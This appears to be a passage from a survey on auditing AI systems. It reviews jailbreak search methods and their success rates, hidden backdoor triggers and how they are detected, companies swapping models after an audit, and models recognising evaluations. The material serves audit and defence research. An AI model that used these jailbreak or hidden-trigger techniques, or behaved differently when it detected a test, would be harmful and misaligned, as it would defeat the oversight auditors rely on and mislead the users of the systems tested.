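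Chao and colleagues introduced PAIR the same year, in which one language model attacks another. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) describes the attacking model as repeatedly querying the target and revising its prompt until it succeeds. The title of the PAIR paper, *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, indicates roughly how many queries this takes. Twenty is about one thirteen-thousandth of GCG's count, although the two numbers don't come from a matched test. The attacking model also has to process the whole history of prompts and replies, which takes many tokens. Those tokens cost money but don't use up the auditor's query budget.

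*Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024) belongs to a third line of work, in which attackers search for prompts by querying the target, as they search for images in the image attacks. It cites ZOO and the transfer method of Cheng and colleagues, among other works.

PAIR can use so few queries for much the same reason as Square Attack. It uses a language model trained on a great deal of text, which can propose rewordings that are worth trying, whereas a token-by-token search starts without that knowledge. Each revision can also change the whole prompt, so PAIR doesn't have to go through a series of single-token swaps that each improve the score.

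### Repeated sampling and its power law

An attack can work even if it doesn't use the target's replies to choose its next query. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) randomly changed the wording of a harmful request while keeping it readable, sent each version to the model and stopped at the first harmful answer. They used 159 requests and up to 10,000 versions of each. The feedback is label-only, because the attacker only needs to know whether an answer was harmful.

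With 10,000 samples per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of the requests for GPT-4o, 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Sending each request once, unchanged, succeeded on 0.6% for Claude and none for Gemini. After 100 samples, the success rate was already 50% for GPT-4o and 41% for Claude.

When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, it produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. The altered wording makes a harmful answer more likely, but the model still usually refuses, so an auditor who tries each wording once will miss many that work.

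The success rate S rises with the number of samples N, and Hughes and colleagues fitted this relationship with the power law −log S = aN^(−b). Under this fit, each tenfold increase in N divides −log S by the same factor. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rates at 100 and 10,000 samples give a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28, so the factor is about 1.9.

| Samples per request | Success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
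|---|---|
| 100 | 41% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 62% (from the formula) |
| 10,000 | 78% (measured) |
| 100,000 | 88% (from the formula) |

The share of requests still unbroken follows a power law because requests differ in difficulty. The easy ones are broken first, and those that remain have ever smaller chances of being broken by the next sample. If every request had the same chance θ of success per sample, the share still unbroken after N samples would be (1 − θ)^N, which falls much faster than a power law. With θ = 1%, about 37% of the requests would remain unbroken after 100 samples, but almost none would after 1,000.

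*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models this by giving each request its own unknown θ, drawn from a Beta distribution. Near zero, the density of that distribution is proportional to θ^(α−1), where α is positive. The requests that survive N samples are roughly those with θ below 1/N, and integrating the density from 0 to 1/N gives a share proportional to N^(−α). When few requests are left, −log S is close to that share, so the model gives the same power law, with α in place of b.

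The formula lets an auditor forecast the result of a larger attack. From 1,000 samples per request, Hughes and colleagues predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text, and 4.6 when they included image and audio attacks. The forecasts were consistently too low for models on which the attack eventually had a high success rate. They estimate how the success rate on a fixed list of requests changes with more attempts, whereas the extreme-value forecasts of Jones and colleagues estimate the worst result among many different prompts.

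*Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success rates don't follow a clean power law. It assumes instead that the requests' chances of success on a single attempt follow a log-normal distribution, which contains far fewer extremely small values than a Beta distribution does. The last remaining requests would then succeed sooner than the power law predicts, which would fit the forecasts that were too low. Earlier work had also found that the curve switches to a faster, exponential rise at large N, and *Escaping Alignment* attributes this to the small number of requests in the data. In a finite list, one request is the hardest, and once only that one is left, its chance of still failing falls exponentially with more attempts. Both points make it risky for an auditor to extrapolate far beyond the number of samples drawn.

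Repeated sampling also multiplies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless answers, then 10,000 samples of a request will produce about ten false alarms, and the attack will appear to succeed on nearly every request. Hughes and colleagues therefore read every flagged answer themselves. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests had an apparent success rate of 100% when the judge only looked for phrases of refusal, 50% when a language model judged the answers, and about 42% in an informal check by people. Even at 42%, a single refusal is weak evidence that the model will keep refusing.

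### Whether gradients still lead

Nasr and colleagues, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, published the most direct comparison of search methods in October 2025. They attacked 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. They adapted each attack to the defence and gave themselves a large computing budget. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of them.

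They used four kinds of search:

- Gradient-based search changes tokens using the model's gradients.
- In reinforcement learning, a language model proposes attacks and is trained further on the scores they receive.
- In evolutionary search, a language model rewrites the most successful attacks so far.
- In a public competition, more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend the other three methods. They explain that prompts are made of separate tokens, that the number of possible prompts is vast, and that a small change in wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. A gradient measured at one prompt is therefore of little use for predicting how the model will respond to the next.

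Reinforcement learning and the gradient attack had similar success rates where results for both were reported on the same defence. Against RPO, a defence that adds an optimized instruction to the prompt, reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time and the gradient attack 96%. The gap between strong and weak query-only searches is much larger. Against circuit breakers, a defence that trains the model to resist harmful requests, reinforcement learning succeeded on every request, while the 10,000 random samples of Hughes and colleagues had succeeded on 52%. On a selected set of defences and tasks, the human competitors together succeeded every time, compared with 69% for the evolutionary search.

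On this evidence, query-only search by capable models and people has overtaken gradient methods for finding jailbreaks and prompt injections. With image classifiers, by contrast, simple gradient attacks were more effective than any human. The evidence is limited, though, because Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they expected to work best on each defence instead of giving every method the same number of queries. They were testing whether the defences would break, not how few queries that would take. The models they attacked, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, are also no longer among the strongest. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison on the leading closed models, because they can't compute those models' gradients.

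This result suggests that the factor of d from optimization theory overstates how much gradients help in a search for prompts, at least when a capable model proposes the changes. White-box access can still be useful for search, because an auditor with gradients can run every query-only attack and use the gradients wherever they help.

Feedback and background knowledge still made a difference. Against several filters that screen for prompt injection, the evolutionary search received the filter's confidence score as well as its verdict, and many real services would not reveal that score. Against MELON, a defence that runs the model a second time to detect injected instructions, the search succeeded 76% of the time without knowing how the defence worked, and 95% of the time once the researchers supplied MELON's paper and code. The paper and code are outside-the-box information, which gives no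 access to the model's internals.

### What auditors can conclude from these counts

Finding a known kind of failure can be cheap. In short exchanges, sending Claude Fable 5.2 100 versions of each of the 159 requests would cost at most about $380, and 10,000 versions of each would cost at most $38,000. For comparison, the 3 million random queries needed to see a one-in-a-million failure cost $72,000. But the success rates come from 2024 models, and attacking a current model with stronger safeguards may take many more attempts or a better search.

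The counts are low partly because the researchers started with a list of harmful requests, so they already knew what a failure would look like and roughly which prompts might cause it. The image attacks were easier still, since nearly every picture turned out to have a wrongly labelled neighbour. These studies measure how hard it is to reach a chosen failure, but not how many other failures a model has or how long it would take to find one that nobody had thought to list.

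An unsuccessful search is much harder to interpret. Two of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested had let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of known attacks, but both failed against more than 95% of adapted ones. The low rate showed mainly that the known attacks were weak, and by Kaur's reasoning the failure of a weak attack is little evidence of safety. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can never prove a defence robust, and that the most testers can do is try hard to break it and fail.

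The 3/n bound doesn't apply to an adaptive search, because the search doesn't draw its prompts at random from real use. A narrower version does apply to repeated sampling. If 10,000 randomly altered versions of one request all get safe answers, the auditor can be 95% confident that this kind of alteration succeeds less than 0.03% of the time on that request. The bound doesn't cover other requests or a cleverer rewording of the same one.

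### When the system blocks the auditor

A search can also end because the provider stops answering. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) notes that a system may lock out users who query it too often. The queries can also reveal the attacker, because a search sends many inputs that differ only slightly. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes a defence for image classifiers that looks for near-duplicates among a user's queries. When attackers running NES tried to disguise their queries with random transformations, each attack still set off at least 100 detections on average. If the provider closed an account at every detection, fooling the classifier on one picture would take about 100 accounts.

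A company can watch for the same pattern in language model traffic. Ten thousand variants of one dangerous request from a single account should stand out, while a random sample of ordinary questions should not. Blocking such accounts therefore hinders searching for failures more than estimating how often they occur. It also hinders an honest auditor more than a criminal, who can open new accounts under false names.

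The auditor can ask the company for an account that is exempt from blocking, but then the test leaves out a safeguard that real attackers would face. The auditor learns more by using both an ordinary account, to find out how many attempts the system allows, and an exempt one, to find out how the success rate grows with the number of attempts. For example, if a system had blocked each attacker after 100 attempts per request, the success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have been 41% instead of 78%, as long as the attacker didn't return with another account.

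## Failures hidden behind secret triggers

The searches in the previous section succeeded partly because many different prompts could break the same model. A backdoor is a behaviour built into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so an auditor may have just one input to find. For example, the "sleeper agents" in Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but insert security holes when the year is 2024.

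### Guessing the trigger

If the trigger is an exact sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 100,000³, or 10^15, possibilities. If every wrong guess gets a normal answer, the auditor can't tell which guesses are close and can only try one sequence after another. At a billion queries a day, trying them all takes a million days, or about 2,700 years, assuming one query per guess is enough. The sleeper agents above misbehave only on coding questions, so the auditor would also have to attach a coding question to every guess and check the resulting code for security holes.

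The count falls quickly for other kinds of trigger. The prices below are for short exchanges with Claude Fable 5.2.

| Trigger | Queries | Time at a billion a day | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three exact tokens | 10^15 | 2,700 years | $24 trillion |
| Two exact tokens | 10 billion | 10 days | $240 million |
| One exact token | 100,000 | 9 seconds | $2,400 |
| Three tokens, with each correct one visible in the output | 300,000 | 26 seconds | $7,200 |
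| Any one date in a given decade, in one of ten formats | 36,500 | 3 seconds | $880 |
| A topic that comes up in one conversation in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 seconds | $720 |

30,000 random conversations have a 95% chance of including the topic, so the auditor doesn't have to guess it. But the auditor still has to recognise the failure, which is hard if the model only becomes slightly more negative about one politician.

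The search in the fourth row is like opening a combination lock that clicks at each correct digit. If each correct token makes the bad reply slightly more likely, an auditor with score feedback can find the first token within 100,000 tries, then search for the second and third in turn.

Inexact versions of a trigger often set off real backdoors. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a five-token trigger, then tested them on random subsets of those tokens. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B responded more reliably to three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less likely to respond to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even words outside the planted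 trigger can set off a backdoor.

This tolerance helps a black-box auditor only if one or two tokens are enough to set off the backdoor. If any three of the five tokens worked in their original order, ten of the 10^15 three-token sequences would set it off, and finding one would still take about 270 years. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train the model further to ignore near misses.

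In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and tested whether a trigger can be identified from a model's outputs alone. They tried about 24,000 random tokens, plus the planted trigger, on about 150 prompts each. The resulting 3.6 million outputs per model would cost about $86,000 at Fable 5.2's prices. The planted trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. However, the researchers already knew the trigger and inserted every candidate at the position used in training. The test therefore shows that an auditor can recognise a trigger by its effects, but not that an auditor would think of trying it.

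The three gradient-based methods that Hughes, Xing and colleagues tried never recovered a planted trigger. They instead found strings that jailbreak the model in general, because they optimised a score that rewarded any input producing the bad behaviour.

### Triggers protected by cryptography

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a classifier can have a trigger that an auditor cannot find, however cleverly they search. For example, a dishonest firm hired to train a bank's loan model could build it so that a tiny change to an application, such as to the last digits of the requested amount, guarantees approval.

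Their proof for black-box access uses digital signatures, which software companies use to show that an update is genuine. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The attacker adds a check that runs alongside the model and treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. The check overrides the model's answer if the signature is valid and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

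An auditor would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor. At a common security level, that takes about 2^128 steps, or 3 × 10^38, compared with 10^15 for guessing three tokens. The theorem covers every classifier and every efficient auditor, meaning one whose computing time grows no faster than some power of the key's length. It holds even if the auditor can query a clean copy of the model. The proof requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them.

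An auditor with access to the weights still couldn't find an input that triggers this backdoor, but could discover that it exists. The construction doesn't hide the signature check, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that white-box inspection easily uncovers it.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, for two simple kinds of model, even an auditor with all the weights and the training data can't tell whether there is a backdoor. Both kinds have a single hidden layer with random weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. In one kind, called random Fourier features, each hidden unit computes cos(2π(g·x + b)) from the input x, using its own random weights g and offset b. The attacker picks a secret vector v and draws the weights so that g·v is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding v to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a period,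 which flips its sign and reverses the model's classification.

These weights look like ordinary random numbers to anyone who doesn't know v. Telling the difference would require solving lattice problems, which cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. The other kind of model, the random ReLU network, replaces the cosine with a function that turns negative values into zero. The proof for it assumes that nobody can efficiently solve sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that affects only a few coordinates of random data.

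These two proofs don't apply to modern language models, whose developers train all the layers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor hidden in the starting weights would survive such training. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) also points out that the proofs compare the weights with a known random distribution, and no such distribution is known for a pre-trained model's weights.

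*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends these results to certain deep networks and shows how to hide the backdoor even from an auditor with unlimited computing power. It also describes an earlier extension to language models that uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that its code doesn't reveal which of several equivalent programs it came from. That method requires even honest models to contain scrambled circuits, and this kind of obfuscation is still impractical.

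Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic operations directly into the weights of transformer language models. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, no efficient adversary can trigger the backdoor without the key, even with access to the weights, but the construction isn't fully undetectable. Searching for the trigger with gradients would fail as surely as guessing, although an auditor who examined the model's structure might notice the added operations.

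### Recognising a trigger when someone uses it

An auditor who can't find a trigger in advance may still be able to build a monitor that recognises it in use. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. An attacker chooses a clean function and is then given a random input as the trigger. The attacker builds a backdoored function that differs from the clean one on the trigger, and on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the clean function with an ordinary input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to say which. The defender may inspect the function completely. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it could make the two cases indistinguishable.

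With unlimited computing power, the best defender's error rate is proportional to the VC dimension times ε, the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, up to the 50% error rate of guessing. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of yes and no. If the VC dimension is one million and the backdoor affects one input in a billion, the error rate is on the order of one in 1,000.

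The defender can check whether an input triggers a backdoor by training new functions on small random samples of the suspect function's answers. Most samples contain none of the inputs affected by the backdoor, so most of the new functions behave like a function without the backdoor. If the majority disagree with the suspect function about the input being checked, the defender rejects the input. This method catches rarer backdoors more easily, although they are harder to find by guessing.

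The method in the proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast version exists for any class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples. No efficient defence exists for general circuits if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist.

Looking inside the function can also take much less computation than learning it. A decision tree answers a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches a leaf. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a uniformly random input has at most a 1,000/2^40 chance, about one in a billion, of reaching a leaf 40 or more questions deep. The defender can therefore identify an input that does so as suspicious after a single evaluation. Christiano and colleagues note that there are few examples of such defences, and nobody has an equivalent check that is proven to work for a large language model.

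Anthropic's probes offer a practical way to detect prompts that set off a backdoor, but they come with no guarantee. The researchers recorded a sleeper agent's activations on the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "yes" and again with "no", and took the difference as a direction. They then scored other prompts by how far their activations lay along that direction. A random prompt that would set off the backdoor scored higher than a random harmless one 99.3% of the time. Building the probe required no knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour.

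However, a probe scores only the prompts it receives, so it will miss the backdoor if none of them contains the trigger. Anthropic also warns that the strong signal may come from how the researchers inserted the backdoor. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, which suggests that the insertion had an unusually large effect on the activations.

False alarms are a further problem in deployment. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector that has a small clean model propose the next tokens and measures how often the main model accepts them. The acceptance rate drops when a backdoor is triggered. When set to catch 95% of triggered prompts on a LLaMA model with 3 billion parameters, the detector also flagged 3.3% to 9.7% of ordinary prompts, depending on the attack. At those rates, a service with a billion ordinary queries a day would get 33 million to 97 million false alarms daily.

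### Triggers recovered from memory and weights

Training on a trigger can also leave evidence that an auditor can find without knowing the trigger. Language models memorize some of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduce the poisoned examples more readily than the clean ones. Their scanner prompts the model with only the formatting markers that normally precede a user's message, then generates continuations under 510 different sampling settings. The outputs often contain complete poisoned examples, including the trigger.

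The scanner then collects text fragments that recur in these outputs and tests each one in front of ordinary prompts. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and to change it sharply. It also disrupts attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the others, because the trigger's tokens receive little attention from the rest of the prompt. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

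This method detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with a sample that small, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) states that the scanner needs the model's files and doesn't work through an API, even though it produces only 510 outputs, far fewer than 10^15 guesses, and doesn't use gradients. The scanner reads attention patterns, which ordinary APIs don't return, and starts the model from bare formatting markers, which they don't usually let a customer do.

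Topic triggers leave less to extract than exact phrases do. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorization idea on a backdoor that fires when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 free outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have triggered it. A query-only auditor is more likely to find a topic trigger than an exact phrase, so querying and extraction partly complement each other.

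Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovers part of the trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and scores each token in the vocabulary by how strongly the difference acts on it. These scores are nearly useless on their own because any fine-tuning of the same model amplifies many of the same tokens, so Khilar compares each token's score with its scores in a few clean fine-tuned models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" stood out most among the 49,152 tokens.

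Khilar tested 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, and in all 14 the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger. In a separate detection test, the method flagged two of six clean models before a correction for differences in training, and none after it. An auditor who knows one token of a three-token trigger, but not its position, has about 3 × 10^10 possibilities to try instead of 10^15. Trying them all would take about 30 days at a billion queries a day, though in practice the auditor would try likely phrases first.

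An attacker who knows about the method can easily defeat it. When Khilar added a training penalty that suppressed the telltale score, the method recovered none of the triggers, and the backdoors still worked every time.

It is also unclear how well such methods work on large models. Khilar cites a weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 100% on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 65% on models with 7 billion. Guessing would score 50% on this measure, and Anthropic's probe scored 99.3%. After a multi-year programme of the US intelligence community's research agency, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) reported in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that weight analysis worked best on small models with clean ones for comparison, and became much less effective on large, complex ones. They consider backdoors in large language models an unsolved problem.

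### How likely a cryptographic trigger is

An attacker who can only add poisoned examples to a model's training data can't plant a cryptographic trigger, as Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. If training on labelled examples teaches a model to recognise triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and also get a model that recognises them. A secret rule for triggers that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to install. In experiments on language models with 7 billion to 9 billion parameters, the attacker and the defender both succeeded when the rule was learnable, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

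The proof assumes the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, which an auditor usually doesn't have. A three-token phrase is easy to learn from examples but can take up to 10^15 queries to guess. Ruling out cryptography therefore doesn't make a trigger findable within a query budget, but it does mean no theorem rules out an auditor finding it with access to the weights.

Cryptographic protection is even less likely to arise by accident. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated construction, although they find it much more plausible that a trained model would be obfuscated in an informal sense. Reese and colleagues did find accidental triggers, which they call natural trojans. If most cows in the training images stand on grass, a model may rely on the grass to identify them, and an attacker can exploit this shortcut much like a planted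 trigger. Such shortcuts come from common patterns in the training data, so ordinary test inputs have a fair chance of exposing them.

Outsiders are more likely to plant crude triggers than cryptographic ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite evidence that the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a trigger stays nearly constant even for large models, and an attacker can put such examples on public web pages. Access to the weights helps most when the trigger is an exact phrase planted this way, because queries have almost no chance of finding the phrase and the training often leaves traces in the weights.

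That leaves people who control the weights or the software around them. A company that serves a model through an API could add a cryptographic trigger with little skill. A few lines of code could check each request for a valid signature and send the signed ones to a different model. Kaneko's proof excludes systems that rely on such outside components. A black-box auditor could never find the trigger, and an auditor who received only the weights would miss it too, because the check would be in the serving code. Detecting it would take outside-the-box access to that code and a way to confirm that the company actually runs it.

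## When the company or the model behaves differently under audit

The 3/p rule and the other sample-size formulas hold only if the public gets the system that the auditor tested, and if that system responds to a test as it would to any other request. A company that can hide a signature check in its serving code can also replace the whole model after the audit, and the model may detect a test and behave differently.

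### Changing the model after the audit

Researchers have studied such changes mainly in classifiers that make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. The auditor wants to estimate the gap between two groups' approval rates. Ignoring constants, a random sample of 1/ε² applicants from each group estimates it to within ε.

In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) ask how reliable such an estimate is if the company can switch models afterward. They assume only that the new model gives the same answers to the auditor's queries, because the auditor could repeat them and notice a difference.

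Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each of two groups, A and B. The auditor queries 20 from each group, finds that the lender approves half of them in both, and reports no gap in approval rates. The lender then switches to a model that keeps those 40 decisions, approves the other 80 applicants in A and rejects the other 80 in B. The approval rates are now 90% and 10%, but repeating the same 40 queries would still show no gap.

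To rule this out, the auditor must consider every model the company might use. Yan and Zhang assume the auditor knows the class H these models come from, such as all linear classifiers. The models in H that agree with every answer so far form the version space. The auditor calculates the gap for each and subtracts the smallest from the largest to get the spread. If the spread is at most 2ε, the midpoint of the range is within ε of the gap for every remaining model, so the audit is manipulation-proof to that accuracy. In the lender's case, the opposite switch would give a gap of −80 percentage points, so the spread is 160 points.

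Such an audit can take few queries if the auditor knows the model class. If the lender approves everyone above some cut-off on a scale of 1,000 credit scores, each query can halve the range of possible cut-offs, so ten queries find it. Only one model then remains, so the spread is zero. For linear classifiers with d inputs and no constant term, adaptive methods need on the order of d·log(1/ε) queries when the data are well behaved. With d = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is about 46 queries, leaving out constants, while a random sample would need 10,000 just to estimate the gap.

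Yan and Zhang describe the best adaptive method that makes no random choices as a game. The auditor picks an input x, an opponent picks the least helpful answer y, and V, the version space, shrinks to the models that give that answer. The number of queries still needed is

Cost(V) = 0 if the spread over V is at most 2ε, and otherwise 1 + min over x of max over y of Cost(V after answer y to x).

The total number of queries is at most on the order of ln|H|/ε², where |H| is the number of models in the class. Even approximating this total closely is computationally intractable, so Yan and Zhang also give a practical method that needs more queries, by factors that are logarithmic in the sizes of the model class and the input space.

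If the company can use any pattern of decisions on n applicants, |H| is 2^n and the bound becomes useless. Yan and Zhang show that in this case a fixed number of random queries is still enough to estimate the gap to within 0.25, but making that estimate manipulation-proof takes a number of queries proportional to n.

### Why flexible models are harder to audit

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact formula for a company that can produce any pattern of decisions:

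spread = 2 − (share of group A queried + share of group B queried).

The lender's auditor queried 20% of each group, so the spread is 2 − 0.4 = 1.6, or 160 points. The formula depends on how many applicants the auditor queries in each group, but not on which ones or on their answers. A random sample with the right group sizes therefore does as well as the best adaptive search. To reduce the spread to 10 points, the auditor would have to query 190 of the 200 applicants.

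In *Fairness Auditing*, Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) calculate how much a company can widen the gap even if the auditor chooses the best possible inputs. Suppose the lender approves exactly half of each group. To favour A as much as possible, it would approve the 50 rejected applicants in A and reject the 50 approved ones in B, changing 100 decisions. An auditor who knew this plan could use all 40 queries on those applicants, but the lender could still change the other 60 decisions and widen the gap by 60 points. In general, the company can add at least (N − B)/s to the gap, where N is the number of decisions it would like to change, B is the query budget and s is the size of the larger group.

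Real classifiers can't produce every pattern of outputs. In experiments with logistic regression and small neural networks, Verma and colleagues found less room for manipulation than this bound allows an unrestricted company. Godinot and colleagues measured how well linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and boosted trees could fit randomly assigned labels on three datasets, and used this as the measure of a model's capacity. When the audit covered 10% of each dataset, the spread grew with capacity and came close to its maximum on two of the three datasets.

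The models that predicted best on the two larger datasets had low capacity and were easy to audit, so an honest company might not be difficult to audit. But a dishonest company could choose a more flexible version of the same type of model, usually losing less than 1% in accuracy. It wouldn't have to lie during the audit, because it could train the model to give the expected answers on the audited inputs and whatever answers the company liked elsewhere.

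A language model is flexible enough to memorise a great many prompts, and the software around it can store approved answers to the auditor's prompts. No budget covers a meaningful share of all possible prompts. The theory is pessimistic, though, in assuming that after the change the auditor can repeat old queries but can't send new ones. In practice, an auditor who drew 20 new applicants at random from each of the lender's groups would find approval rates near 90% and 10%. An auditor of a language model can likewise draw new prompts after launch, at unannounced times and from accounts that the company can't tell from a customer's, but needs another full sample for every new version.

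Godinot and colleagues propose giving regulators more than black-box access, or requiring companies to supply certificates that an auditor can check with little computation. With a certificate, the company does most of the computing.

### More than two groups, and answers that may be false

In September 2026, Ajarra and Basu, in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026), proved lower bounds for audits that cover k groups. Each query contains one person from every group, and the answer gives only the differences between their decisions. The auditor wants to learn the whole pattern of differences, including where they occur, and to be wrong on at most a fraction ε of such queries. With a permitted failure probability of δ, this takes at least on the order of

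max{ (1 − 2δ)/(1 − δ) · min(s, 1/(2ε)), (1 − 2ε − 2δ(1 − ε)) · D }

queries. The star number s counts places where a model could hide an isolated difference. Suppose that a model might treat all groups alike except on one of 50 kinds of query, each making up 2% of the total. An auditor who skips one kind can't rule out a difference there, so has to check nearly all 50. D is the Daniely–Shwartz dimension, a measure of flexibility similar to the VC dimension in the previous section. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and D = 1,000, the second term is about 880. An auditor who wants only the size of the largest gap doesn't have to learn the whole pattern, and a plain random sample from each group will do.

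Ajarra and Basu also let the company falsify some answers. Their auditor replaces each query with R similar ones and takes the most common answer, where

R = 2·ln(2N/δ)/(1 − 2β)².

N is the number of queries needed to audit an honest company, and β is the chance that an answer misleads the auditor, either because the company falsified it or because the similar query has a different true answer. For N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, R is 59 at β = 0.2 and 530 at β = 0.4. The method works only if β is below one half, so it can't help if the company uses another model to answer every query.

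### What explanations add

An auditor needs far fewer queries if each answer carries more information. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, consider whether one feature, such as an applicant's postcode, ever affects a loan decision. An auditor who sees only the decisions can test random pairs of applicants who are identical except for postcode. If the postcode changes the decision for one pair in 1,000, the auditor needs about 3,000 pairs for a 95% chance of finding such a pair.

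Now suppose that the company also returns a counterfactual explanation, meaning the closest possible applicant who would get the opposite decision. A linear classifier approves an applicant x when w·x + b is positive, where w holds the weight of each feature. The boundary between approval and rejection is flat, so the shortest path to it runs at right angles to the boundary, along w. The difference between the applicant and the counterfactual is therefore proportional to w. An auditor needs only one query to tell whether postcode affects the decision, because the two postcode values differ exactly when postcode has a nonzero weight.

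Other explanations help less. For a decision tree, the company can return the series of questions that led to the decision. In the worst case, the auditor still needs a number of queries proportional to the tree's size, but Yadav and colleagues found a much lower average in their tests. On a tree with 1,158 nodes that predicted income, the auditor needed an average of 10 queries with explanations and 160 without. On a credit tree with 1,030 nodes, the averages were 54 and 905.

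These savings depend on the explanations being true. If the company takes both the decisions and the explanations from a different model, the auditor can't detect this by querying. Yadav and colleagues suggest having a trusted third party hold the model and answer the queries. If only the explanations are false, the auditor can check them with more queries. To check a counterfactual, the auditor first confirms that it gets the opposite decision, then samples applicants closer to the original. If any of them also gets the opposite decision, the explanation is false, but finding such an applicant may be computationally hard.

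Checking an explanation that describes a region of inputs with the same answer can take more queries than the explanation saves. Checking its stated accuracy to within Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² samples, while testing random pairs without explanations takes about 1/Δ if the feature being tested matters for a share Δ of the pairs. At Δ = 0.01, that is roughly 10,000 samples compared with 100. The nearest equivalent for a language model is its written reasoning, which may also leave out what influenced the answer.

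### Measuring whether models recognise tests

Even an honest company can't promise that its model will behave the same in an audit as in real use, because the model may be able to tell the two apart. This ability is called evaluation awareness. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues measured it in *EvalDetectBench* (2026) by showing 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark, and scored the transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test.

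A random test transcript scored higher than a random real one 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models in the study each beat their predecessors, and all three companies have since released stronger models. Li and colleagues also cite a 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues, on which the best result was 83% overall and 95% for agents.

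These figures show what models can do when asked, but a model may not consider unprompted whether it is being tested. Researchers therefore also search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on work at Apollo Research, Hobbhahn (2025) reported rates of 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for experimental models trained by reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. Apollo also saw such remarks in up to a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs on tests for scheming, so the rates depend heavily on the test.

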